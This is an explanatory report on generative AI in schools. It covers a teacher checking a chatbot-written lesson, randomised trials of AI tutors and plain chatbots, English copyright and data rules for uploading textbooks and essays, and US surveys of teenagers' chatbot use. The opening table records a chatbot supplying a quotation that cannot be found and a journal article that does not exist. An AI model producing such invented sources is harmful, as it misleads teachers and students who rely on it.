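| In the deciding vote, 52.3% chose Canada | Correct | 2 |
| Joseph Smallwood campaigned to join and became the first premier | Correct | 1 |
| The worksheet's answer for the winning margin is about 7,000 votes | Correct | 1 |
| A quotation from one of Smallwood's speeches | She cannot find it anywhere | 12 |
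| A journal article for further reading | The journal exists, but the article does not | 8 |
| The lesson meets a numbered curriculum requirement | The number comes from an old version | 6 |

The check takes 34 minutes. The first five claims take only eight, because any good encyclopedia covers the events. The other three take 26, mostly because ruling out a false source takes longer than confirming a real one. A real article usually appears in the first search. To be reasonably sure that an article doesn't exist, she has to try the journal's website, look at the right volume and perhaps search again under a different spelling.

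If writing the lesson herself would have taken an hour and the chatbot took five minutes, she still saved 21 minutes. With five new lessons a week, though, checking would take almost three hours, and on a busy Sunday evening she might well skip it. A teacher outside her subject would need longer and be less likely to suspect that there had been two referendums.

She could cut the time by giving the chatbot the curriculum document, a speech from the provincial archives and an article she already trusts. That would nearly eliminate the three slowest checks, though she would still need to make sure that the chatbot had quoted the sources correctly.

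Checking that all 450 references in the Education Accord existed would have taken 37.5 hours at five minutes each, or about one working week of an 18-month project.

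## A maths experiment in a Turkish high school and the trials that followed

In autumn 2023, researchers let some students at a Turkish high school practise maths with GPT-4, which gave many wrong answers, and then tested everyone without it. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did better on the practice problems than students without AI, but worse in the exam.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) reported these results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which a scientific journal published in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail. The experiment was a randomised trial, in which chance decides who uses a tool, so that researchers can attribute differences in results to the tool.

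### How the experiment worked

Nearly 1,000 students from about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17) took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's maths curriculum. The teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied. Students then worked through practice problems and finally took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and practice and exam scores both counted towards final grades.

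Only the practice period differed between groups. Some classes had their textbooks and notes but no AI. Others had a plain chatbot, much like ChatGPT, instructed to help the student solve the problem. The rest used a hint version of the same chatbot, with instructions for GPT-4 to give hints but never the full solution. Those instructions also included the teachers' correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

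One problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The slope is 2/3, and the answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A student who asked the plain chatbot "what is the answer?" would usually get a complete solution, which could be right or wrong. The hint version had instructions to ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, a common mistake, it would explain that the equation was not in a form that shows the slope directly.

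Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the work, so teachers' expectations could not affect the scores. The table shows the no-AI group's average scores. Each chatbot group's scores are those averages plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

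The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hint version made no clear difference to exam scores.

The 17% loss amounts to 5.4 points out of 100 on a hard exam. Allowing for chance, the true loss could be between about one and ten points. This estimate adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teachers and a few other differences. A simpler comparison, which Bastani and colleagues had planned before the experiment, gave a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. There is therefore good evidence of a loss at this school, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

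The exam came straight after practice, so it doesn't show what students remembered weeks later. The students were also fairly privileged. More than three-quarters of those in the main analysis had two parents with college degrees, and 62% had a private tutor.

### Why the plain chatbot lowered exam scores

Students might have learned the wrong methods from GPT-4. To see how often it made mistakes, the researchers asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Its answers were correct 51% of the time. The reasoning was faulty in 42% of answers, and 8% contained arithmetic errors.

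The researchers found no clear sign that students did especially badly on exam problems resembling the ones GPT-4 got wrong, as they should have if its faulty reasoning had misled them. GPT-4's mistakes did affect practice scores, however. The plain chatbot raised these by an estimated 36 points on problems that GPT-4 always got right, but on problems where its reasoning was always faulty, students did about nine points worse than they would have done without AI.

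Arithmetic errors and faulty reasoning in GPT-4's answers lowered practice scores by similar amounts, as one would expect if students were copying. Students who followed the working should have noticed the arithmetic errors more easily.

The chat records also suggest copying. In the last session, students using the plain chatbot asked for the answer in 36% of their first messages about a problem. They repeated the question in another 26% and asked for help in only 9%. With the hint version, the most common first message by then was the student's own attempt at an answer. Students also spent 13% more time with the hint version.

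Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". To learn how to find the equation of a parallel line, a student has to work out that the slope matters, calculate it and notice any mistakes. A student who copies the equation can get full marks for the practice problem without doing any of this, and then has to do it alone for the first time in the exam.

This explanation is convincing, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which is too uncertain to rule out no loss. The hint version also differed from the plain chatbot in two ways, since it had the correct solutions and withheld them. A fourth group, with a chatbot that always gave the correct answer, would have helped show which difference mattered.

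Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so students who copy from them will usually get the practice problems right. If copying caused the lower exam scores, more accurate models will not prevent them.

### Better scores and more learning

The experiment shows that doing better with AI is different from learning more. A practice score reflects the chatbot's help as well as the student's ability, while the exam measures what the student can do alone.

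Students misjudged how AI had affected their learning and exam results. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than students without AI. Those who had used the hint version thought they had done better in the exam, although they had not. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time than the no-AI group in return for AI help.

Both chatbots narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but in the exam the gap was about as wide as it was without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores could have wrongly concluded that the weaker students were catching up.

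A university study found a similar split between homework and exam results. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) gave an AI tutor to about half of the 148 students on a discrete mathematics course. While only these students had access to the tutor, they averaged 99.6% on homework, compared with 96.6% for the others. The two groups' exam scores were not significantly different.

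### University students who used ordinary chatbots

The strongest evidence that plain chatbots don't always harm learning comes from adults. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use any AI tool, and the rest could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took a short test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without help.

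Researchers often report such results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are, so that they can compare different tests. The plain chatbot in Turkey lowered exam scores by about 0.19 SD. In a group of 100, a drop of that size would move an average student from the middle to about 58th place.

At Middlebury, access to AI raised scores on the first test by 0.28 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average student up to about 39th place out of 100. A week later, the gain was 0.21 SD. Students who had been allowed to use AI for their first essay also wrote somewhat better second essays.

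Both test results have weaknesses. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduced the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules during the second test, a week later, but the gain on that test was small enough, given the number of students, that it could be due to chance.

The gains seemed to depend on what students asked the AI to do. Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the chat records, which showed that 61% of AI users worked with the chatbot, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The students who had AI do the work submitted much better first essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. They scored lower on the second test than students without AI, although the difference could easily be chance. Students who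 worked with the chatbot still scored 0.24 SD higher.

This comparison is much weaker than the main result. The 9% were only six or seven people, and they chose to use AI this way, so they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, found no overall effect of AI access in a larger experiment. They had 572 students at the University of Nottingham in England study Esperanto, an invented language, then take an exam without AI. While studying, some students could only browse the web, some could use ChatGPT, and some could use ChatGPT and got written advice on how to learn with it.

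Contractor and Reyes found that students with ChatGPT alone scored 0.04 SD higher than students who browsed the web, while students with ChatGPT and written advice scored 0.12 SD lower. Either difference could be due to chance. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions, and those who copied and pasted the most scored below the average for students without AI. Students given the advice pasted fewer questions but did not score higher on the exam, so telling students to use a chatbot well may not be enough.

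Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other trials, including the Turkish and Nottingham ones, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI. This average is hard to apply to schools because most of the trials involved university students, several of them in medicine or dentistry. Only five tested schoolchildren, and two of those, in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, produced clear gains.

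Another of the five trials involved children aged 10 to 17 who were learning to program. AI raised their performance by 1.67 standard deviations while they had access to it, but made no detectable difference on a test straight afterwards. In the remaining trial, at a Chinese high school, five weeks of AI feedback on physics homework had small effects on exam scores that could have been due to chance.

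### Tutors that hold back the answer

Developers can also design AI tutors to make copying harder. Google's LearnLM team tested such a tutor with Eedi, an online maths platform, in May and June 2025 and described the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. The tutor used LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and asked questions to help students find their own mistakes.

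When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. Students were randomly assigned to get a written hint, chat with a human tutor or chat with LearnLM. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change or replace it before the student saw it.

After this help, 93.0% of students with LearnLM and 91.2% with a human tutor answered the same question correctly on their second try, compared with 65.4% of those with a written hint. The first question on the next topic was a better test of learning, as students answered it before getting any more help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint.

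LearnLM outperformed human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial is good evidence that supervised AI can do about as well as a human tutor, and weaker evidence that it can do better.

The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged. When they later reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The LearnLM team reports this as an error rate of 0.1% across all messages. But the review did not cover the messages tutors had approved unchanged, so it could have missed errors in those.

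In 44% of their edits, the tutors changed the pace of the conversation, often because a student was tired of being questioned. Accuracy was not their main reason for stepping in. One tutor described students who had the right answer and wanted to move on while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. Without supervision, LearnLM might have lost their attention, so the results do not show how well it would teach alone.

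Alp Sungu, one of the lead researchers in Turkey, later helped test a tutor that worked without human supervision. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14) in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. In March 2026, the students spent one maths lesson on a practice program. Half had an AI tutor that took them through their mistakes step by step. The others used the same program without AI and saw a worked solution after each mistake.

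The researchers also required some randomly chosen students to get three questions in a row right before moving on. They expected this to give students more reason to understand the AI's help, because copying one answer would not solve the next question.

Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but needed fewer tries to recover from a mistake. On a test a week later, AI made almost no difference for students who had been free to move on. Among students who had to get three questions in a row right, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher on the test question that matched their first exercise, a difference that was only marginally significant.

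The three-in-a-row rule made students much more likely to get three correct answers in a row during practice, but it did not raise later test scores on its own. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that some students may have managed this by guessing or repetition. A good record in a practice program can therefore overstate learning even when students have no AI.

### Why the results differ

The trials tested different ways of using AI, and compared them with different alternatives.

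| Students | AI available | Comparison group | Result on later questions without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Plain GPT-4 | Books and notes | 0.19 SD lower |
| Turkish high school | GPT-4 with hints only | Books and notes | No clear difference |
| Middlebury undergraduates | Any AI tool | Web without AI | 0.28 SD higher at once, 0.21 SD a week later |
| Nottingham university students | ChatGPT, with or without advice | Web without AI | No clear difference |
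| British students aged 13 to 15 | LearnLM, checked by human tutors | Human tutors alone | 5.5 points higher, but uncertain |
| Tennessee students in grades 6 to 8 | AI tutor with the three-in-a-row rule | Same program and rule without AI | About 3 points higher on one question, but uncertain |

The comparison group affects how impressive each result is. In Turkey, students without AI had only books and notes, while those in Tennessee saw a full solution after every mistake. An AI tutor has less room to improve on a good program than on a textbook. Matching a human tutor, as LearnLM did, is a considerable achievement.

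Restrictions on the chatbot clearly mattered in Turkey, where both versions used the same model at the same school. But the Middlebury students gained with ordinary ChatGPT, so a plain chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Their task may have helped, because asking a chatbot to explain gene editing is a way to learn facts that might be tested, whereas a student can copy the answer to a maths problem without reading the working.

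Study time also matters. Students in the Middlebury session had a fixed period and few other things to do, so AI could not shorten their study time by much. Most used the full 35 minutes, and those allowed to use AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. A teenager at home can have a chatbot finish the homework in five minutes and then stop studying. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding that widespread AI use would raise learning overall.

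However, a fixed study period does not guarantee a gain. The Turkish students also practised during lessons, and the Nottingham students studied in a supervised laboratory.

Age could be part of the explanation, since undergraduates at a selective college may be better than 15-year-olds at judging when they need to think for themselves. But the Nottingham students were at university too, and AI did not help them overall. None of these trials tested teenagers and adults on the same task, so they cannot show how much age matters.

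### What this means for homework

In the Turkish experiment, students who used the plain chatbot learned less than those without AI, but students who used the hint version did about as well as those without AI. The experiment is often taken as proof that AI harms learning. FutureEd, an education think tank, wrote that students who used AI to study maths "ultimately learned less than students who practiced without it", which is true only of the plain chatbot.

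The experiment also took place in class, so it is only indirect evidence about homework. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It followed the homework and exam results of 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in their results after they started with the change among other students over the same period.

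After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Average homework time dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Scores fell by 18% in high school entrance exams and by 24% in college entrance exams, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it. Strömberg and colleagues think these students had AI do the work. Students who used AI but spent about as long on homework as non-users had only small losses.

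The study was not a randomised trial, so its figures need more caution than the Turkish ones. Students decided when to start using AI and reported their own use. Some may have turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, and would have done worse in exams anyway. Students who kept spending the usual time on homework may also have been more motivated than those who rushed.

Still, the Chinese results fit the chat records from Turkey and the weaker evidence from Middlebury. Together, they are good evidence that students learn less when they use AI to get homework answers instead of working them out. They do not show that all use of AI for homework harms learning. A student who tries a problem, asks for a hint and then finishes it alone is using AI much as the Turkish hint version was meant to be used.

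The harm from using AI for homework therefore depends on how many students use it to get answers. That was the most common use in Britebound's survey of American teenagers, though some of them may only have been checking their own work. Teachers cannot tell from homework marks which students are learning, because copying can raise marks too. Having students solve a few similar problems in class, without AI, would give a much better indication.

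## England's copyright rules for AI in schools

In the Turkish experiment, the hint version of the chatbot worked from solutions that teachers had written for it. A teacher who wants similar help from an ordinary chatbot will often paste in someone else's work, such as a textbook page or student essays. Copyright law limits what the teacher may paste in and what the school may do with the result.

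Copyright gives the creator of an original work control over who may copy, publish or sell it. It arises automatically and protects the way someone expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies across the United Kingdom. The main guidance for schools in England is the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), last updated in August 2025. The UK government's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), a set of training materials for school staff, quotes the current rules on copyright and applies them to examples.

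### Infringement and plagiarism

People infringe copyright when they copy a protected work without permission and no legal exception applies. A student plagiarises by presenting someone else's work as their own, even with permission to copy it. Naming the author avoids plagiarism but does not replace permission.

| What happens | Plagiarism? | Infringement? |
|---|---|---|
| A student hands in a Shakespeare sonnet as her own | Yes | No, because the poem is out of copyright |
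| A student hands in a chatbot's essay as his own | Yes | Usually not, unless the essay reproduces a protected work |
| A school puts a whole textbook on its public website and names the author | No | Yes, without the publisher's permission |
| A school's online magazine prints a student's story that includes three uncredited pages of a new novel | Yes | Almost certainly |

AI has also made copyright infringement easier. *AI is normalising the theft of school photos* (Whittaker, 2026) describes parents who use it to remove watermarks from school photographs. The parents infringe the photographer's copyright, but they don't pretend to have taken the pictures.

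The Hingham parents' argument that AI is not an author makes more sense in copyright law, where a text with no human author may have no owner.

### Who owns a student's essay

A student of any age owns the copyright in an essay she writes, even if a teacher set the question. The Department for Education said in the October 2023 version of its guidance that original work was likely to include anything that shows working out or goes beyond multiple-choice answers. Half a page explaining a maths problem would probably count, unlike a page of ticked boxes.

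A teacher's employer is likely to own the lesson plans the teacher writes for work, according to the UK government's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for companies that supply schools.

Schools must not let anyone train an AI model on students' original work without permission, unless a copyright exception applies. Training copies the work and adjusts the model to fit it, and a company may not be able to undo the effect of one essay afterwards. A teacher cannot give permission for a student, because the teacher does not own the copyright in the student's work.

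The government's documents differ slightly on who can give permission for a minor. Under the guidance, a parent or guardian gives permission when the student is too young to consent, so a 17-year-old might be able to decide alone. The product standards require a parent's or guardian's permission for everyone under 18. A school that follows the stricter rule satisfies both.

It is less clear whether a school needs permission to use a tool that does not train on what people enter. In 2023, the department warned that generative AI "stores and learns from the data it is given". This no longer holds for every product, because some professional versions do not train on users' text, though free versions often do. But pasting an essay into any chatbot makes a copy, and copying normally needs permission.

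The government advises schools to have permission for any use of students' intellectual property, a legal category that includes copyright. A school could argue that students who hand in essays for marking implicitly agree to whatever copying the marking requires, including the use of an approved AI tool. This argument is reasonable for feedback on a single essay, but the government's guidance does not endorse it, so asking parents for permission at the start of the year would be safer.

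### Uploading a textbook chapter

Suppose a biology teacher at a state school in England uploads a chapter of the class textbook and twenty essays by her 15-year-old students to a chatbot. She asks for a worksheet on photosynthesis that addresses the mistakes in the essays. She uses the worksheet in class, then sells it on a website for teachers.

Her school already has permission to copy the chapter in several ways. The Department for Education buys licences for all state-funded primary and secondary schools, according to its *Copyright licences for state schools in England*. One comes from the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which collects payments for authors and publishers. Under CLA's *Schools Licence*, staff may copy one chapter or 5% of a book, whichever is greater, and share it with the class.

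The teacher could therefore scan the chapter from a copy the school owns, put it on the school's secure network and write a worksheet from it herself. She could also shorten or translate extracts as a teaching exercise, as long as she credited the book and made clear she had adapted them.

Uploading the chapter to a chatbot probably falls outside the licence. The December 2023 terms (CLA, 2023) do not mention AI, but they restrict digital copies to a secure network that only approved students and staff can access, and prohibit most other copying and distribution. A chatbot usually runs on a company's computers outside that network.

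The terms allow a school to use an outside contractor to make digital copies, but the contract must forbid the company to keep any copy and must let CLA take action against the company directly. A standard chatbot account is unlikely to meet those conditions.

CLA's dealings with other customers also suggest that schools need a new permission. CLA's *Workplace generative AI permissions* lists several business licences and a public administration licence that now let staff put published text into certain paid-for AI tools, up to the same limit of a chapter or 5%. The schools licence is not on the list. The NHS's *Can I upload articles to AI tools like ChatGPT or Copilot* reports that CLA said the NHS licence did not cover generative AI. CLA has an interest in selling broader licences, so its view does not settle the law, but a school that ignored it would be taking a risk.

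The schools licence may soon change. In July 2026, Publishers' Licensing Services, which works with CLA on behalf of publishers, asked publishers whether to add AI permissions to the education licences. ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026) says the permissions would let staff and students use licensed extracts with AI tools for teaching and learning, but not to train models. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026. Until CLA adds these permissions, schools should not assume they have them.

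Without a licence, the teacher would have to rely on a copyright exception. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains that teachers may copy a work to illustrate a point if the use is fair, non-commercial and credited. It gives the example of showing a few lines of poetry on an interactive whiteboard. Uses that would undermine sales of teaching materials are not allowed, and a worksheet made from a whole chapter could easily replace the publisher's own workbook. Pasting in one paragraph and asking for three questions about it would be much easier to defend.

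Another exception lets researchers copy works so that software can analyse them, but only for non-commercial research. Making a worksheet is teaching, so this exception is unlikely to cover it.

Learning on Screen's *AI and copyright in education*, advice for colleges and universities, warns that pasting a full chapter into an AI tool can infringe copyright even if the user only wants a summary. The government's advice to schools is stricter, saying that staff must not share copyrighted material with an AI tool without the owner's permission. Teachers should therefore ask the publisher first, or use material the school owns or that has an open licence. An English teacher could paste in the text of *Macbeth*, but not the notes from a modern edition.

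### Uploading twenty essays

The essays belong to twenty students, so the teacher needs permission for each essay if the chatbot might train on them. The students are 15 and therefore minors, so their parents or guardians have to give that permission. If three parents refuse or do not reply, she has to leave their children's essays out.

Schools need separate processes for copyright and data protection. Removing students' names from their essays does not solve the copyright problem, because someone still owns the copyright in each essay. Permission to use an essay also leaves the data protection problem unsolved, since a parent could agree to that use but object to sending the child's personal information to an AI company.

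The teacher could avoid uploading the essays by reading them and typing a list of the mistakes in her own words, such as "several students think plants only respire at night". Copyright does not stop her from describing a common misunderstanding. This would take longer but would also avoid most of the data protection problem.

### Using and selling the worksheet

Whether the worksheet itself infringes depends on what it contains. New questions about how plants use light are unlikely to infringe, since the textbook's publisher does not own the facts of photosynthesis. A worksheet could infringe if it reproduces the book's diagrams or several of its explanations, even if the chatbot has changed a few words, or if it prints a student's paragraph for the class to correct. The earlier upload can still be unlawful even if the worksheet copies nothing.

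The licence would cover a worksheet that the teacher adapted herself from a licensed extract for use within the school, but it does not clearly cover one that began with an unlicensed upload. CLA requires even licensed copies to stay within the school, so staff may not share them with other schools in the same academy trust (a group of schools under one management).

Publishing the worksheet on the school's website would create a further risk, because a chatbot can reproduce protected work from its training data, which the teacher might not recognise, as well as from her upload. To reduce this risk, the government advises schools not to publicly share content that is largely AI-generated. *Your guide to using generative artificial intelligence in education* (Craig and Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a school that posts AI-generated images on its website.

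The government calls this risk "secondary copyright infringement", which is slightly misleading. Under the 1988 Act, secondary infringement mostly means dealing in copies that someone knows, or has reason to believe, are infringing. Putting protected work online without permission is normally primary infringement, which requires no such knowledge. A school may therefore be liable even if nobody recognised the copied passage.

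Selling the worksheet is the clearest mistake if it contains any protected part of the chapter. The licences the department buys cover only non-commercial educational use within the school, and the teaching exception also excludes commercial use. CLA promises to pay a licensed school's legal costs and damages when a copyright owner complains, unless the school has seriously breached the licence. A sale could also infringe the students' copyright if the worksheet includes their writing, because permission to upload an essay for feedback does not cover selling extracts from it.

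Even if the worksheet contains nothing protected from the chapter, the essays or the model's training data, the teacher may not be entitled to sell it. If she made it as part of her job, any copyright in it probably belongs to her employer, and she would need the school's agreement.

### Who owns what AI produces

Some chatbots' terms of use, such as OpenAI's, give the user any rights the company has in the output, but a company cannot transfer a copyright that does not exist. Whether a worksheet made with a chatbot has any copyright depends on the law and on how much of it the teacher created.

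In the UK, normal copyright rules apply if a teacher using AI makes enough creative choices herself, for instance by rewriting the questions it generates and planning their order. If she types one request and uses the result unchanged, an unusual British rule may apply instead: section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which covers computer-generated works with no human author. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* quotes the rule, which treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as its author.

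It is not obvious who that person is when a teacher uses a chatbot. The teacher wrote the request, but the AI company built and ran the system that produced the worksheet. A worksheet with no human author might also fail to qualify for the protection that section 9(3) seems to offer, because copyright protects only original writing and courts usually look for originality in an author's own creative choices.

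The UK government would prefer to remove this protection, but for now it is keeping section 9(3) in force and monitoring how people use it. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, followed a public consultation. According to Artquest, an advice service for artists, most respondents thought works made with AI as a tool should have copyright, but works made wholly by AI should not. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a commentary on the report, says any change is likely to follow the same distinction.

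The United States has no equivalent rule. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that existing law protects only human authorship. The office thought that, with current technology, a prompt alone does not give users enough control over the output to be its authors. People can still have copyright in their own text where it remains visible in the output, in creative changes they make to the output, and in the way they select and arrange AI-generated material. The office decides each case on its facts.

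American courts have also required a human author. In Thaler v. Perlmutter, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Because Thaler had claimed no human author, the ruling did not decide how much a person must contribute.

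The teacher's unchanged worksheet would therefore have no copyright in the United States and uncertain copyright in the UK. She and her school might be unable to stop another website from copying and reselling it. If she had substantially rewritten it, the school could claim copyright in her contribution in both countries. None of this affects the publisher's rights, because a worksheet can infringe a textbook's copyright even if it has no copyright of its own.

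### The dispute over training data

AI companies have trained many models on copyrighted work without permission, and Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) calls the legality of this the "big open question". In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled on 29 September 2026 that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters product (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026)). Ross was a competitor with a search tool, not a chatbot, so the ruling does not settle whether companies such as OpenAI can legally train on copyrighted work. Two federal judges in California had ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, an American exception to copyright. Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.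 In the UK, the High Court rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim in 2025 that the AI company Stability AI had infringed its copyright. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. It took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warns that the appeal will leave some questions open. The government no longer favours letting companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out, and plans no immediate change to the law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026).

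These cases are mainly about what AI companies did before a school bought their products. A ruling against a company could make its chatbot more expensive or force it to withdraw a model, but would not normally make a school responsible for the training. Even if the company won, teachers would not gain permission to upload textbooks. A school that trained or adapted a model on its own collection of books and essays would itself have to consider whether copyright law allowed the training.

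In autumn 2026, a dispute began over Aila, an AI lesson assistant that Oak National Academy offers teachers. Oak is a publicly funded body that provides free lessons for schools in England. The Publishers Association demanded that Oak suspend Aila until it could show that the tool works without publishers' materials or anything derived from them. *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool* (Kenney, 2026) reports that publishers had supplied the materials during the pandemic. Oak replied that the association had not identified any specific material whose copyright Oak had infringed.

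The accusation is unproven and is aimed at Oak, not at teachers who use Aila. But it shows that teachers can't assume a tool complies with copyright law just because a public body provides it. Schools that depend on Aila should keep copies of their lesson plans in case Oak has to suspend it.

### Student data and age limits

Student essays often contain personal information, and UK data protection law applies to it regardless of copyright. A school needs a lawful reason to use the information and must explain the use in language students understand. Students also have rights over their data, including the right to get a copy and to have mistakes corrected. The government tells staff not to enter personal data into an AI tool unless the school's data protection officer has approved it and the school has completed a full risk assessment.

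According to Craig and Douglas, the Department for Education recommends that schools avoid putting personal data into AI tools. Deleting names helps but may not be enough, because an essay about a parent's illness, for example, could still identify the student to anyone who knows the family. Staff should also use only the tools their school has approved, since a teacher's personal account may have weaker protections.

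AI companies also set their own age limits. OpenAI's terms have required ChatGPT users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. Anthropic has required users of its consumer chatbot, Claude, to be adults. These limits can change, and school-managed accounts may have different rules, so schools need to check the current terms for each product they use.

A tool may be unsuitable for school even if a student is old enough to use it under the company's terms. The government considers most free tools unlikely to be appropriate for students because they lack the necessary safeguards and may learn from what students type. It has also consulted on a safety certification scheme for education technology and AI products, according to the Department for Education's *Data protection in schools*. Certification could save each school from investigating every product itself,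 but staff would still have to decide which essays and textbook pages they may put into a certified tool.

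## Unequal AI use and guidance in American schools

Some American teenagers' only access to AI is a free chatbot on a phone, though England's government considers most free AI tools unsuitable for students. Others have a paid subscription, their own laptop, a parent who uses AI at work and a teacher trained in it. The term "digital divide" covers such differences in access to technology, skill in using it and benefit from it.

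Suppose three students have the same homework on quadratic equations. Ana has no internet at home, so she can't use a chatbot. Ben has a connection, but nobody has shown him a better way to use a chatbot than pasting in the questions and copying the answers. Carla knows to ask for hints, but she is still learning English and struggles to follow the explanations, so she learns less from them than a fluent classmate would. A home connection would solve Ana's problem and a lesson on asking for hints would help Ben, but neither would help Carla.

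### Who uses chatbots for schoolwork

In Pew's survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025, McClain and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic teenagers were more likely than white teenagers to use chatbots for schoolwork, and much more likely to use them for most of it. New technology often reaches richer households first, which suggests that poorer students would be left without AI, but the survey's results are mostly evidence against this.

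| Group | Teenagers surveyed | Have used a chatbot for schoolwork | Do all or most schoolwork with one | Find chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 279 | 60% | 18% | 38% | 7.8 |
| Hispanic | 492 | 62% | 16% | 32% | 6.1 |
| White | 536 | 49% | 6% | 22% | 4.9 |

The differences between Black and Hispanic teenagers are small enough to be chance, but white teenagers clearly differ from both groups. The contrast is sharper among those who had used a chatbot for schoolwork. About 30% of the Black users and 26% of the Hispanic users did all or most of their schoolwork with one, compared with 12% of the white users. (Pew had too few Asian teenagers in its sample to report their answers separately.)

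Income shows a similar pattern. In households earning less than $30,000 a year, 20% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 15% in households earning $30,000 to $75,000 and 7% in those earning more. McClain and colleagues report race and income separately, so their figures don't show how much of the racial difference comes from income.

The racial gap in using ChatGPT for schoolwork seems to have opened quickly. According to beSpacific's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*, 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers in Pew's 2024 survey had used it this way, compared with 22% of white teenagers, but there was no such gap a year earlier.

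Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, surveyed 1,510 young people aged 9 to 17 and found little difference by family income in who used generative AI or how. Gillian Hayes, one of the researchers, said in CSBA's *New survey details teen AI-use* that the result shocked them, because new educational technology commonly puts richer students ahead.

Income still affects access somewhat. In the same 2025 Pew survey, 62% of teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, compared with 52% in poorer households (figures reproduced in infoDOCKET, 2025). However, the poorer teenagers were more likely to rely on some chatbot for most of their schoolwork.

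*Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) analysed RAND surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 young people aged 12 to 18. Higher-income parents used AI more themselves and gave their teenagers more encouragement to use it. Diliberti thinks this could contribute to an income gap in AI use for school. In Pew's survey, 56% of parents earning at least $75,000 said they talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% of those earning less than $30,000. But 59% of each group were comfortable with chatbots helping with schoolwork.

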